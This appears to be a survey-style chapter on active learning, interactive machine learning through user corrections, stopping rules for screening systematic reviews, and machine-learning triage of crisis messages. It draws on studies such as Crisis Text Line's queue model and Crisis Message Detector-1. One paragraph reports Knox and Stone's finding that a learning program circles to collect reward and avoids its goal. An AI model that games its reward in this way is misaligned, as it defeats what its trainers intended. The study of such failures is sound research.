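Uncertainty sampling can make things worse, since it tends to select items that no number of labels will settle. Zhu proves that for some problems, the error of any method that queries uncertain items falls no faster than 1/*B*, where *B* is the number of labels. Random labelling achieves the same rate in the simple cut-off problem.

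The saving also shrinks with flexible models, because each answer settles fewer other labels. With a single cut-off, one answer settles the labels of hundreds of other messages. If the urgent messages could form any pattern, each answer would settle only one label, and the expert would have to read all 1,023. Most real problems fall between these extremes. Suppose the urgent messages form one block of ten, somewhere in the order. Halving can't begin until a query lands inside the block, and finding it by asking about every tenth message can take 102 queries. A few more queries then find its edges. Neural networks can represent far more patterns than this, so the theory guarantees a much smaller saving for them unless the data happen to be simple.

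Zhu avoids both obstacles by letting the model abstain. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and slightly less than the expected penalty of a random guess for an abstention, say 0.49. Once the labels show that an item is near an even split, the model can leave it to a person instead of having to settle it. Under this scoring, Zhu proves that the number of labels needed grows only with a power of log(1/ε), however noisy the data are, and extends the result to neural networks. Zhu compares the abstaining model with the best model that must always answer, and the main proof assumes that some model in the class under study gives the true probabilities.

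However, the bound also grows with the complexity of the model and with 1/γ², where γ is the gap between the penalty for abstaining and one half. At a penalty of 0.49, 1/γ² is 10,000. The theorem therefore shows that the number of labels needed rises slowly as the required accuracy increases, but that number may be large to begin with.

### Measured savings

How much a method saves depends on what it is compared with. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared three ways of teaching a model to classify words. They asked for the label of a word, for the most positive or most negative of four words along with its label, or for a full ranking of four words with a mark where the positive words end. A label carries at most one bit of information, while a marked ranking has 120 possible outcomes and can carry nearly seven bits. The table shows what each method took to reach 75 per cent accuracy when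 the algorithm chose the words. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the cut-off | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Labelling randomly chosen words took more than 2,000 answers, so active learning from labels alone saved at least a third of them. Ranking cut the number of answers by a further 85 per cent but the time by only 42 per cent, because each ranking takes four times as long as a label. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then had the algorithm choose the type of question that was expected to give the most information per second. Given the response times they had measured, it asked people to rank ten words at a time. They report that this cut learning time by more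 than 57 per cent compared with active learning from labels alone.

The response times came from real people, 83 for picking a word and 63 for ranking, but a program generated the answers from existing ratings of each word. This assumes that an answer doesn't depend on tiredness or on the other words in the list. By the fitted formula, ranking ten words takes about 44 seconds, and people who do that for most of an hour may well get slower or sloppier. The best question also depends on the screen design. Under another set of response times, picking from two words gave the most information per second.

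Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a much larger saving at Google, in finding advertisements that break safety policies, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large set of advertisements from a written definition. The system then groups the "clickbait" and "benign" ones separately, looks for groups that overlap, and picks pairs of very similar advertisements with different labels for experts to judge. This combines uncertainty sampling, since the pairs lie where the model is most likely to confuse the two labels, with diversity sampling, since the system favours pairs that cover more of the data when experts can't review them all. The system uses some of the experts' labels to train the model and the rest to test it. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each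 other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task with two small language models, and compared the results with the same models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. On the easier task, the larger model (3.25 billion parameters) reached a kappa of 0.56 with the experts after training on about 400 examples, against 0.36 when trained on the crowd labels. On the harder task, it reached 0.38 with about 250 examples, against 0.23. The smaller model (1.8 billion parameters) gained essentially nothing in kappa, but it matched its crowd-label performance with a few hundred times less data. The factor of 10,000 in the title comes from larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

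The experiment changed both how the examples were chosen and who labelled them. The selected examples had expert labels, while the comparison set had crowd labels, which agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. There was no third group of a few hundred randomly chosen advertisements with expert labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the selection. Krause and Chang say that the method needs expert agreement above about 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. Both changes probably mattered, because a random sample of 400 advertisements would contain at most about four clickbait ones.

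The same division of labour has spread to training chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with a language model's judgements and ask people only about selected cases.

### How the choice goes wrong

Every scoring rule relies on the model trained on the starting labels. If the class of interest makes up 1 per cent of the pool and the project starts with 50 random labels, the chance that none of them belongs to that class is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 per cent. In that case, the model's training labels contain no evidence that the class exists. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example, the project needs 299 random labels, a serious obstacle for anyone looking for rare messages from people in crisis.

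The problem can persist after the first examples are found. Suppose all the early examples of clickbait are about miracle diets. The model may confidently classify fake celebrity news as benign. As long as it does, uncertainty sampling will not select those stories for labelling, so the new labels will not reveal the mistake.

One remedy is to keep part of every batch random. Another is to search for early examples by keyword, although this finds only the kinds somebody thought of. *Active Transfer Bagging* (2026) proposes using a related dataset that already has labels to pick the starting set for a new one, so that the first model learns from a broad range of the data and its uncertainty estimates are realistic. At Google, the written definition of clickbait took the place of a starting set. Clickbait made up less than 1 per cent of the traffic, but violating advertisements made up about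 40 per cent of the examples that Krause and Chang ended up with. The experts saw only advertisements near the boundary between the model's two classes, so they would probably never have seen a type of clickbait that the model placed far from that boundary, among the benign advertisements.

#### When the model changes

Labels often outlast the model that chose them. In *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009), Burr Settles warned that a training set built through active learning is tied to the type of model that selected it. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) discusses this "test of time" as a neglected problem. Lowell and colleagues measured the effect on four labelled text datasets. They hid the labels and revealed only those for the items the active learner selected. They then trained either the same model or a different one on those items, and compared it with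 a model trained on the same number of random items.

Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9 per cent of the cases when the model that chose the data also learned from them, but in only 37.5 per cent when a different model learned from them. In one of the worst cases, a committee of recurrent neural networks chose product reviews for labelling. A convolutional network trained on those reviews classified 65.2 per cent of the test items correctly, compared with 74.1 per cent after training on random reviews. The recurrent network also did worse when trained on its own choices than on random reviews, though by less than three points.

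At least one scoring rule beat random sampling for 75 per cent of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But a project has to pick its rule in advance, and checking that choice would mean labelling a large random sample, which is the work it was trying to avoid. On another task, picking out the names of people, places and organisations in text, active learning helped consistently, even when the model changed.

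These models are long out of date. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) repeated the test with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being trained for a particular task. Its results were much more encouraging than the earlier one. Reusing data chosen with one transformer to train another was generally reasonable, although on most datasets it worked for some combinations and failed for others. *σTransfer* (2026) uses a small network to choose which examples to label for a larger one of the same design, after adjusting the small network so that the two have similar uncertainties. A project that expects to change models can also label a random portion of its data, which will suit any successor.

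#### When the queries become the test

A random portion is also useful for testing. Queried items are difficult by design, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary data. Suppose a model is unsure about 1,000 items in a pool of 10,000, and gets 30 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the other 9,000 wrong. It makes 480 errors, an error rate of 4.8 per cent. If the labelled set contains 200 of the uncertain items and 100 of the others, the model will get about 62 of the 300 wrong, so its measured error rate will be about 21 per cent.

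If the project recorded how it chose the items, it can correct the figure. Uncertain items make up a tenth of the pool, so the estimate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.8 per cent. The correction fails when some items had no chance of selection, because weighting can't account for items that nobody looks at. The Google experiment has this limitation because its kappas come from the boundary cases that experts reviewed. They compare the two training methods on hard advertisements but don't show how well either would do on live traffic.

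Deliberately selecting test items can give a more precise estimate than random sampling if the results are weighted correctly, though it is much easier to get wrong. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used other models' predictions to help choose test items for the language model Llama-2 70B. After 400 labels, the estimate's error was between a third and a half of the error from random sampling when the prompt contained no worked examples, but about the same when it contained a few.

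### Screening studies for systematic reviews

In a medical *systematic review*, researchers try to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. They search databases with broad terms and may get thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Someone then has to read the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full.

ASReview, a widely used open-source program, applies active learning to this job. The *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) runs ASReview's original method inside a web browser. The reviewer first labels a few relevant and irrelevant records. A simple classifier then uses the words in each remaining record to estimate the probability that the record is relevant, and the program shows the most probable ones first. After every decision, the program retrains the classifier and reorders the list.

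The program shows reviewers the records it rates most likely to be relevant, whereas uncertainty sampling would choose the ones it is least sure about. The methods differ because their purposes differ. An advertising filter needs labels to train a good model, and the labelled advertisements are of little further use. In screening, reviewers want the relevant studies themselves. The model only has to move those studies to the top of the list, and reviewers no longer need it once they have found them all.

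It is hard to know when that has happened. The simpler of the plugin's two stopping rules is to stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. This is easy to follow but gives no guarantee about how many relevant studies remain. If 35 relevant studies were scattered among 7,000 unread records, or one in 200, the next 100 records would all be irrelevant about 60 per cent of the time.

The other rule, which Max Callaghan and Finn Müller-Hansen published in 2020, is a statistical test. The reviewers choose a target sensitivity, such as finding 95 per cent of the relevant studies, and a confidence level. The test then calculates how likely the recent results would be if the reviewers had not yet reached the target. The test is easiest to understand when the reviewers finish by reading a random sample of the remaining records.

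Suppose reviewers have read 3,000 of 10,000 records and found 95 relevant studies. If they have missed their target of finding 95 per cent of the relevant studies, at least six must remain unread, since 95 out of 101 is just over 94 per cent. A random sample of about 2,750 of the remaining 7,000 records would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing none of those six. So if the reviewers read 2,750 more records at random and find nothing relevant, they can stop with 95 per cent confidence that they have met the target, leaving 4,250 records unread.

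If the target is 99 per cent, missing a single study is enough to fall short, because 95 out of 96 is slightly under 99 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that no relevant study remains, the reviewers have to read 6,650 of the remaining 7,000 records. The ranking may well have put every relevant study in the first 3,000, but confirming this takes nearly as much reading as doing without the program.

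The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise relevant studies. A tired reviewer who rejects one by mistake loses that study and trains the classifier to rank similar ones lower. Both rules also leave reviewers to choose the target. A decision-theoretic approach, as in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), weighs the effort of further reading against the value of what reviewers might find. Missing a trial may matter little if the review already has ninety similar ones, but a great deal if it is the only trial that reported a serious side effect.

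## Letting users train a model through their corrections

In interactive machine learning, the user wants the model itself, chooses which of its mistakes to correct, and sees the effect within seconds. ASReview also retrains after every decision, but its users want only a list of studies.

Batch labelling takes much longer to show results. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped proteins by structure for a team of biochemists. At each meeting the biochemists criticised the groups, for example because two proteins didn't belong together, and the specialists then adjusted the settings and computed new groups for the next meeting. Eventually the specialists grew frustrated and developed methods that let people try many groupings in one sitting. The paper describes updates in interactive systems as rapid, focused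 (each changes one aspect of the model) and incremental (each change is small). A user who dislikes the result therefore has a fair idea of what caused it.

### A session with Crayons

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) brought the term into human-computer interaction research. The paper's program, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning build a classifier that sorts an image's pixels into classes, such as skin and background.

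To build a skin classifier in Crayons, the user opens a photograph of a hand and paints a little of the skin and a little of the background. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and shows how it labels the whole picture. The user then only has to paint where the classifier was wrong. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier finds the hand roughly but labels too much of it as background, so the user paints more skin where the classifier missed it. The second finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin, so the user paints background there. The third gets the hand about right.

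Painting produces labels very quickly. Twenty pictures of 77,000 pixels each could supply over a million examples, but users painted only what needed correcting, so the number stayed around 100,000. Crayons computed more than 150 features for each pixel, but a typical task needs only three to fifteen. The algorithm had to select these itself because users wouldn't know which ones were needed.

Ten people tested Crayons with two learning algorithms, one that updated faster and one that generalised better to new pixels. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of research on correcting image outlines, reports how long they took to build a skin classifier that agreed with a reference 97.5 per cent of the time. They needed between three and four minutes with the algorithm that generalised better and more than ten with the faster one. The original paper reported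 no statistical tests, but a threefold difference is hard to dismiss. Fast updates don't help much if the user has to keep correcting the same kind of mistake.

### Fixing one outline or teaching the next

Many current tools let users correct a model's output by clicking. A doctor clicks on a tumour in a scan and the program draws an outline. Clicking on a part it missed extends the outline, and clicking on healthy tissue included by mistake trims it. Often the model learns nothing from these corrections. In Segment Anything, a general-purpose model of this kind, the clicks are input, like the scan itself. They improve the current outline but don't change the model's parameters, so the corrections don't carry over to the next scan.

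Sporring keeps the two uses apart because a tool can be good at one and worse at the other. Five people outlined organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, with two tools that could also retrain, µSAM and CellPose. They took 0.7 seconds per object with either tool. Their outlines were slightly more accurate with CellPose, scoring 0.76 against 0.72 with µSAM. On separate test pictures, µSAM scored higher than CellPose, at 0.51 against 0.42.

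Corrections can save a lot of drawing when the model learns from them. With Cellpose 2.0, one person corrected the predicted cell outlines in each picture, and the program retrained before showing the next. The person drew 167 objects by hand for one type of picture and 158 for another, compared with 663 and 897 when labelling offline. Part of the saving came from starting with a model already trained on other cells.

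The savings in time are less certain. A physician corrected outlines of 933 hearts while a model called RootPainter3D trained on the corrections. The last ten hearts took about two minutes each, compared with seven by hand, but by then the model had trained on all the earlier corrections. In an experiment with the original RootPainter, two people had equal time to correct a model's output or to label pictures in full. Measurements from the models trained on corrections accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the true values, and those from the models trained on full labels accounted for 75 per cent. This difference is too small to count as evidence for either method.

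Many other tests use a program to simulate a person's clicks. In one set of simulations based on 475,544 real clicks, reaching a good outline took roughly 5 to 29 per cent more clicks than in conventional simulations. Published click counts are therefore probably somewhat too low.

### What a user can tell a learner

Labels give the learner the right answer but not the reason for it, and people often want to tell it more. Amershi and colleagues recount a study in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier and invited any feedback that might correct its mistakes. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, in which they suggested new features, changed the importance of existing ones, and changed what information the program took from the text. The learner uses the main kinds of input in different ways.

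| Input | What the user does | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Paints a patch of skin | Adjusts itself until its answers fit the labels |
| Feature weight | Makes the word "job" count towards "résumé" | Applies the new weight to every message with that word |
| Explanation | Points out that a horse, unlike a zebra, has no stripes | Drops any rule that conflicts with the reason |
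| Demonstration | Flies a simulated drone through a mission | Treats each situation, with the person's action in it, as a labelled example |
| Reward | Praises or scolds a robot's last move | Tries actions and favours those that bring more reward |

The example about the word "job" comes from a program by Kulesza and colleagues that let users ask why a message had gone into one category and not another. The program showed a bar graph of the words it had relied on, and users could change the bars. Its model, *naive Bayes*, treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the weights together. Suppose "job" counts three to one in favour of news over résumés, and the other words in a message favour neither category. The model then gives "news" a probability of 75 per cent. If the user reverses the weight, so that "job" counts three to one in favour of résumés, the probability of news drops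 to 25 per cent, a change that might otherwise have taken dozens of labelled messages.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, study theoretically how much explanations can help a learner. In their protocol, the learner must justify each answer with an earlier example. If it is shown a horse, it might answer "zebra" and point to a zebra it has already seen. The teacher then gives the correct label and a feature that distinguishes the two animals, here the horse's lack of stripes.

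For one artificial problem, a learner with this feedback provably makes at most one mistake, while a learner with labels alone may go on making mistakes forever. In a more natural case, each of several groups of animals has a defining list of features, and any animal outside the groups gets a default label. The number of mistakes is at most the number of groups times the length of the longest list. With five groups and up to four features each, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however many animals it sees. These results assume that the teacher never makes an error. If the teacher sometimes does, for some problems no algorithm can guarantee a long-run mistake rate as low as the teacher's error rate.

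Demonstration suits skills that people can perform more easily than describe. Wekinator, a program for building musical instruments, learns from pairs of gestures and sounds, and generates sounds for the gestures in between. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser with it discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Students learned to give clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the program could do.

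Rewards are easy to get wrong because people tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose a user is teaching a simulated frog to reach water, and gives a point for every step towards it but takes one away for only half of the steps in the other direction. A circle with two steps towards the water and two away earns 2 − 1 = 1 point per lap. Reaching the water ends the exercise, so a program that maximises its total reward will keep circling to earn more points. Knox and Stone found that this bias leads many learning programs to avoid the goal. One remedy is to make the program maximise only immediate reward. They later developed an algorithm that could also learn from long-term reward, and it coped better with unfamiliar situations.

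People also use rewards in ways the learner wasn't designed to interpret. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, users trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. Users were supposed to reward the robot for what it had just done, but some rewarded an empty bowl because they wanted the robot to pick it up next. The robot learned significantly better once the researchers changed the program to treat such rewards as guidance. In another study, people could teach a simulated drone by demonstration, feedback or examples of a concept, and nobody relied on feedback alone.

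Specialists make other kinds of changes to models. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, surveyed 184 papers on visual tools for machine learning. When people used these tools to steer a model's development, they most often adjusted its training settings, followed by its features and its choice of samples. In 15 per cent of the papers, people only inspected the model, with no reported change to it as a result.

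### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. If nearly everything blue in the training pictures is sky, a model can score well by labelling blue things as sky, but it will then mislabel a blue building. Labels for ordinary pictures won't expose this fault, because the model gets those pictures right.

One remedy is to show the user the model's reason as well as its answer, so that the user can correct either. In *explanatory interactive learning*, which Teso and Kersting described in 2019, a user can reject a reason even when the answer is right. The program can then create new training examples in which the irrelevant feature varies and the label stays the same. For example, it can recolour a building's walls blue, grey and red and label every version "building", which makes colour a much weaker predictor of the label.

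*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor built on a similar idea for dividing street scenes into classes such as sky, trees and buildings. The editor highlights areas where the model is unsure, where different models disagree, or where the model seems to have relied on colour or texture. The user clicks to select a whole region and gives it the right class. Corrections fall into three types, according to whether the model relied on a superficial cue such as colour, misplaced an edge, or assumed too much from position, for example by treating anything green near the top of a picture as a tree.

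The model then retrains to minimise

*L* = *L*(ordinary) + 0.5 *L*(corrected) + 0.2 *L*(similar)

The first term is the usual error on labelled pictures, the second is the error on the pixels the user corrected, and the third applies the correction to matching regions in other pictures. Copying corrections can also copy mistakes, and this system looks for matches partly by colour, which caused the trouble. Shaeri and colleagues therefore limit each correction to the five closest matches and require both the colours and the model's internal features to be similar. The system flags doubtful matches for a person to check. After users had corrected 50 pictures, it applied 62 per cent of edits automatically.

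On pictures from 80 environmental monitoring sites, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 59.7 to 68.5 per cent for one of the models. Correcting only superficial cues raised it to 63.4 per cent. In a test with training data designed to link blue with sky, errors on blue buildings fell by 41 per cent. Correcting a picture took 24 seconds on average, compared with 54 using an ordinary click-based tool and 95 for labelling pixel by pixel. The twelve participants in the user study, half of them computer-vision experts, said the editor helped them understand why the model failed.

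These are good results, but it isn't clear how much the reasons contributed. The second term in the formula compares the model's answer with the corrected class, as in ordinary training on labels, and no term represents the user's reason. The accuracy figures compare the corrected models with models that had received no human feedback. A fairer test would give a second group of models the same number of corrections without the reasons.

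### Corrections that do not help

A correction that fixes one case can cause errors in others. Reversing the weight of "job" divides the odds in favour of news by nine for every message that contains the word. If the model had correctly classified a report on unemployment as news, with odds of five to one, the odds would fall to five to nine and the model would misfile it with the résumés. Most people who used Kulesza and colleagues' program made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but they struggled to choose among thousands of words and to understand why one change had altered the predictions for messages that seemed unrelated.

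Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues extended this approach in 2015 and called it *explanatory debugging*. Their program, EluciDebug, explained a text classifier's predictions and let users add, remove or reweight words. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) reports that the explanations helped people understand the classifier and improve it more effectively, although changing the words didn't always produce the most accurate classifier.

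Wu and colleagues' own results were less favourable. They asked 25 machine-learning practitioners to improve a model that classified texts as positive or negative, by adding or removing words and phrases. The participants saw a new score after each change, and the researchers tested the final model on texts they had held back. On average the models did not improve, and the effect of each person's changes looked largely random. Simulated users, following several strategies on different datasets and with different learning algorithms, did no better, except in a few extreme cases where they slightly improved a bad model.

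Part of the problem is that users react to the score they see. If the score comes from 200 texts, a useless change will often gain or lose one or two correct answers by chance. A user who keeps the changes that raise the score and reverses those that lower it will see the score climb while the model gets no better. Raghavan and colleagues had earlier found that people's choice of words helped when the learner had at most 50 documents, where human knowledge should matter most, but Wu and colleagues point out that the study did not check its results on a separate test set. Wu and colleagues' own findings cover one kind of correction on one kind of task, and they don't conclude that interactive learning fails in general. They suggest showing users the effect on the whole model, and asking them to check data quality or analyse errors instead of adjusting single words.

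Letting users undo changes also helps. People who trained CueFlik, an image classifier, built better models in the same time when they could go back to earlier versions. One participant compared working without this option to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

Users don't teach consistently either. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson note that interactive systems usually assume correct feedback, which people typically don't give, especially under a heavy workload. The system can add to that load. In a study by Cakmak and colleagues, people teaching a robot disliked its constant questions, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching. They preferred a version that asked questions only when invited, and it learned just as fast. In studies by Rosenthal and Dey, people labelled most accurately when the system showed them the context and the model's current prediction without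 showing how uncertain the model was.

### What correcting a model does to trust

Letting people correct a system can raise or lower their trust in it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could change its output even slightly. But Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they corrected its plain errors.

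Researchers showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around the faces that an AI system had supposedly found. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 of the photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections during a 45-second pause between rounds. The others only marked each picture as right or wrong, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers. Whatever the participants did, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent in some groups, stayed at 80 in others, and fell from 90 to 70 in the rest.

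People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have had to fix them. However, the groups differed in two ways, since those who corrected the boxes also believed that the system was learning.

The same researchers separated the effect of correcting a system from the effect of believing that it was learning in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The first experiment had 107 participants, including two groups carried over from the 2020 study, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent throughout. Whether people believed that the system was learning made no significant difference. Those who corrected boxes thought the system had declined more over time than the others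 did. According to the abstract, correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in perceived accuracy came close.

The other two experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, used short passages from history and computer-science textbooks. The system identified each passage's subject and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. Letting some participants replace these words with their own had no significant effect on their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. Participants in every group thought the system had improved, though its accuracy was again constant.

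Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference lies in how subjective the feedback is. There is a right answer to whether a box contains a face, so correcting one draws attention to a plain failure. Choosing the five most important words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like shaping the system. This explanation is plausible, but participants in the text experiments also saw the system's reasons, while those correcting boxes did not. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own.

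The evidence that correcting errors reduces trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment. The results show more consistently that people are poor judges of whether a system is learning from them. Participants noticed a real change of 20 percentage points, but when nothing had changed, they perceived a decline in one task and an improvement in the other. Developers who want users to know whether their corrections work should show them the measured accuracy.

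### Personal and shared models

A cellist who trains a gesture recogniser for her own use hears the result of a bad correction and can reverse it. Sahami and colleagues' filter was also personal, since it learned from one user's mail. With a shared model, new users benefit from other people's labels before supplying any of their own. But a correction to a shared model can change what other people receive, and the person who made the correction will probably never find out.

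Suppose 10,000 people subscribe to a newsletter, and 200 of them press "Report spam" because that is easier than unsubscribing. With personal filters, those 200 would stop seeing the newsletter and the rest would still get it. In a shared filter, the 200 reports may be the only labels the newsletter has, because satisfied readers rarely press anything. In that case, every labelled copy is marked as spam, although 98 per cent of subscribers didn't complain. The filter can't count their silence as approval, since many may never have opened the newsletter. Sporring makes a similar point about pictures, where an unmarked area may be correct or the user may not have noticed the mistake.

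Shared models also give people a reason to submit wrong corrections on purpose. Nobody gains by mistraining their own spam filter, but a bulk sender with a thousand accounts could press "Not spam" on its own mail to get it past a filter that many people share. The operator can require reports from many independent users, give less weight to unreliable users, and test each update on mail with trusted labels before releasing it to everyone. These checks delay the updates, and interactive learning depends on fast updates.

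People may put in more effort if they know that others depend on their input. Users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, gave more ratings when the site told them how valuable their ratings were to the community, and more still when it described the ratings' value to people with similar tastes.

A filter can also combine a shared model with a personal one by adding a personal adjustment to the shared score. A single report then has a large effect on the reporter's own mail and a very small one on everyone else's. This works for a newsletter because the filter can deliver it to some people and block it for others. It doesn't help when the system has to make one decision for everybody, such as whether to remove a post from a public site, because somebody has to choose whose corrections count.

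## Sorting crisis messages so that urgent ones are read first

A crisis line has one queue for everybody, so helping one person sooner makes others wait longer. Suppose 30 people are waiting for ten counsellors and conversations average 40 minutes, so a counsellor becomes free about every four minutes. If the line answers people in order of arrival, the last person waits about two hours, even if they are in the most danger. Moving that person to the front cuts their wait to about four minutes and adds four minutes for each of the other 29. The total waiting time is unchanged, with 116 minutes saved and 116 added, but the person in most danger now waits least. Hospitals call this kind of sorting *triage*.

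Crisis lines need triage because they often have more people waiting than counsellors. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the country's 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline received 460,264 calls, 119,747 texts and 92,936 online chats in September 2025. That was 90 per cent more than in July 2022, when the 988 number came into use. Volume in March 2026 was 15 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Officials in five of the eleven states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble recruiting and keeping counsellors. The average wait for a reply to a text ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst.

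### Crisis Text Line's queue

Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, was an early user of automated triage. According to its *Annual Trends*, people contacted the charity more than 1.5 million times in 2025, its busiest year.

Crisis Text Line first sorted its queue using 50 words that staff had chosen largely by instinct, according to its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017). Anyone who used one of these words in their opening messages went to the top. The list included "suicide", so it flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed". It missed "I am walking towards the bridge", which contains none of the words.

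The charity replaced the list with a model trained on counsellors' judgements. After each conversation, the counsellor fills in a survey on the texter's level of risk. The developers matched these answers to the texters' first few messages and looked for words and phrases that were associated with high risk. Their measure, *pointwise mutual information*, is the logarithm of how many times as common a phrase is in high-risk conversations as in all conversations. A phrase found in 1 per cent of all conversations and 8 per cent of high-risk ones is eight times as common in the high-risk ones, which gives a score of 3 in base-2 logarithms.

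On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52 per cent fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13 per cent lower. If the list had missed 30 of every 100 high-risk texters, the model would still miss about 26. But fewer false alarms also help people in danger, because texters flagged by mistake can take places ahead of them in the queue.

A later version, built from neural networks, identified 86 per cent of people at severe imminent risk from their opening messages, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports that the charity's use of machine learning cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. A quarter of them waited more than 35 minutes before the change, and a quarter waited more than 11 minutes after it.

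Sorting leaves the people whom the model misses worse off. In the example above, someone in tenth place waits 40 minutes without sorting. If the model overlooks that person and moves six people from further back to the front, the wait becomes 64 minutes. The training data also lack survey answers for texters who give up before reaching a counsellor. The model can't learn from these people, and there may be many of them on a busy night. In the 988 line's worst month, counsellors answered about 70 per cent of chats.

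### How Crisis Message Detector-1 works

Swaminathan and colleagues' system, Crisis Message Detector-1, finds crisis messages among those that patients send to their care teams at Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. Cerebral has more than 200,000 patients, who write about appointments, medication and other matters. About one message in 200 indicates a crisis, and the system sends these to crisis specialists. It looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, or self-injury without intent to die. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also count as crises.

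A message must first pass a word filter, which lets it through if it contains at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" or "feel terrible". About nine messages in ten stop there. The rest go to a *logistic regression*, a simple model that gives each phrase of up to five words a weight. It adds up the weights, counting a phrase for more if it is rare in other messages, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

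*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of −3 gives a score of about 0.05. If the message also contains a phrase that adds 2 to the total, the score rises to 0.27.

Every ten minutes, a program scores the latest messages and posts those above the threshold to the specialists' Slack channel. Each post includes the message, the time the patient sent it and a link to the patient's record. A specialist reads it, decides what to do, and presses a button to mark it as appropriately or inappropriately flagged. A second program stores this verdict as a label that developers can use to measure the system's performance and retrain it. Staff still read the unflagged messages in the usual way, so a patient whom the system misses gets roughly the same service as before, unlike a texter who is moved back in a queue.

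Collecting the first labels was difficult because crises are rare. Only 17 of 596 randomly chosen messages that had passed the filter were crises. Swaminathan and colleagues then used the crisis team's log to find and label messages that patients had written in the week before each recorded crisis. These 606 additional messages included 365 crises. This was an efficient way to find examples, but the log contained only crises that patients had reported and staff had passed on. Any kind of message that staff tended to overlook would be rare in the log and therefore in the training data.

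### From a preference to a threshold

To choose a threshold, the developers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20.

This preference implies a threshold for showing a message to specialists. In Horvitz's formula, *C*/(*B* + *C*), *B* is the benefit of catching a crisis and *C* is the penalty for a false alarm. With *B* = 20 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.048, so specialists should see a message even if it has only about a one in 20 chance of being a crisis.

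The calculation requires *calibrated* scores. For example, about 5 in every 100 messages with a score of 0.05 should really be crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report using a threshold of 0.01, which they chose by searching for the lowest total penalty. With calibrated scores, that threshold would be right if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of data may explain the low threshold. A third of the labelled messages were crises, so with a miss counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging nearly everything carried a relatively small penalty. On 481 test messages, the model caught 99 per cent of the crises but also flagged 88 per cent of the other messages.

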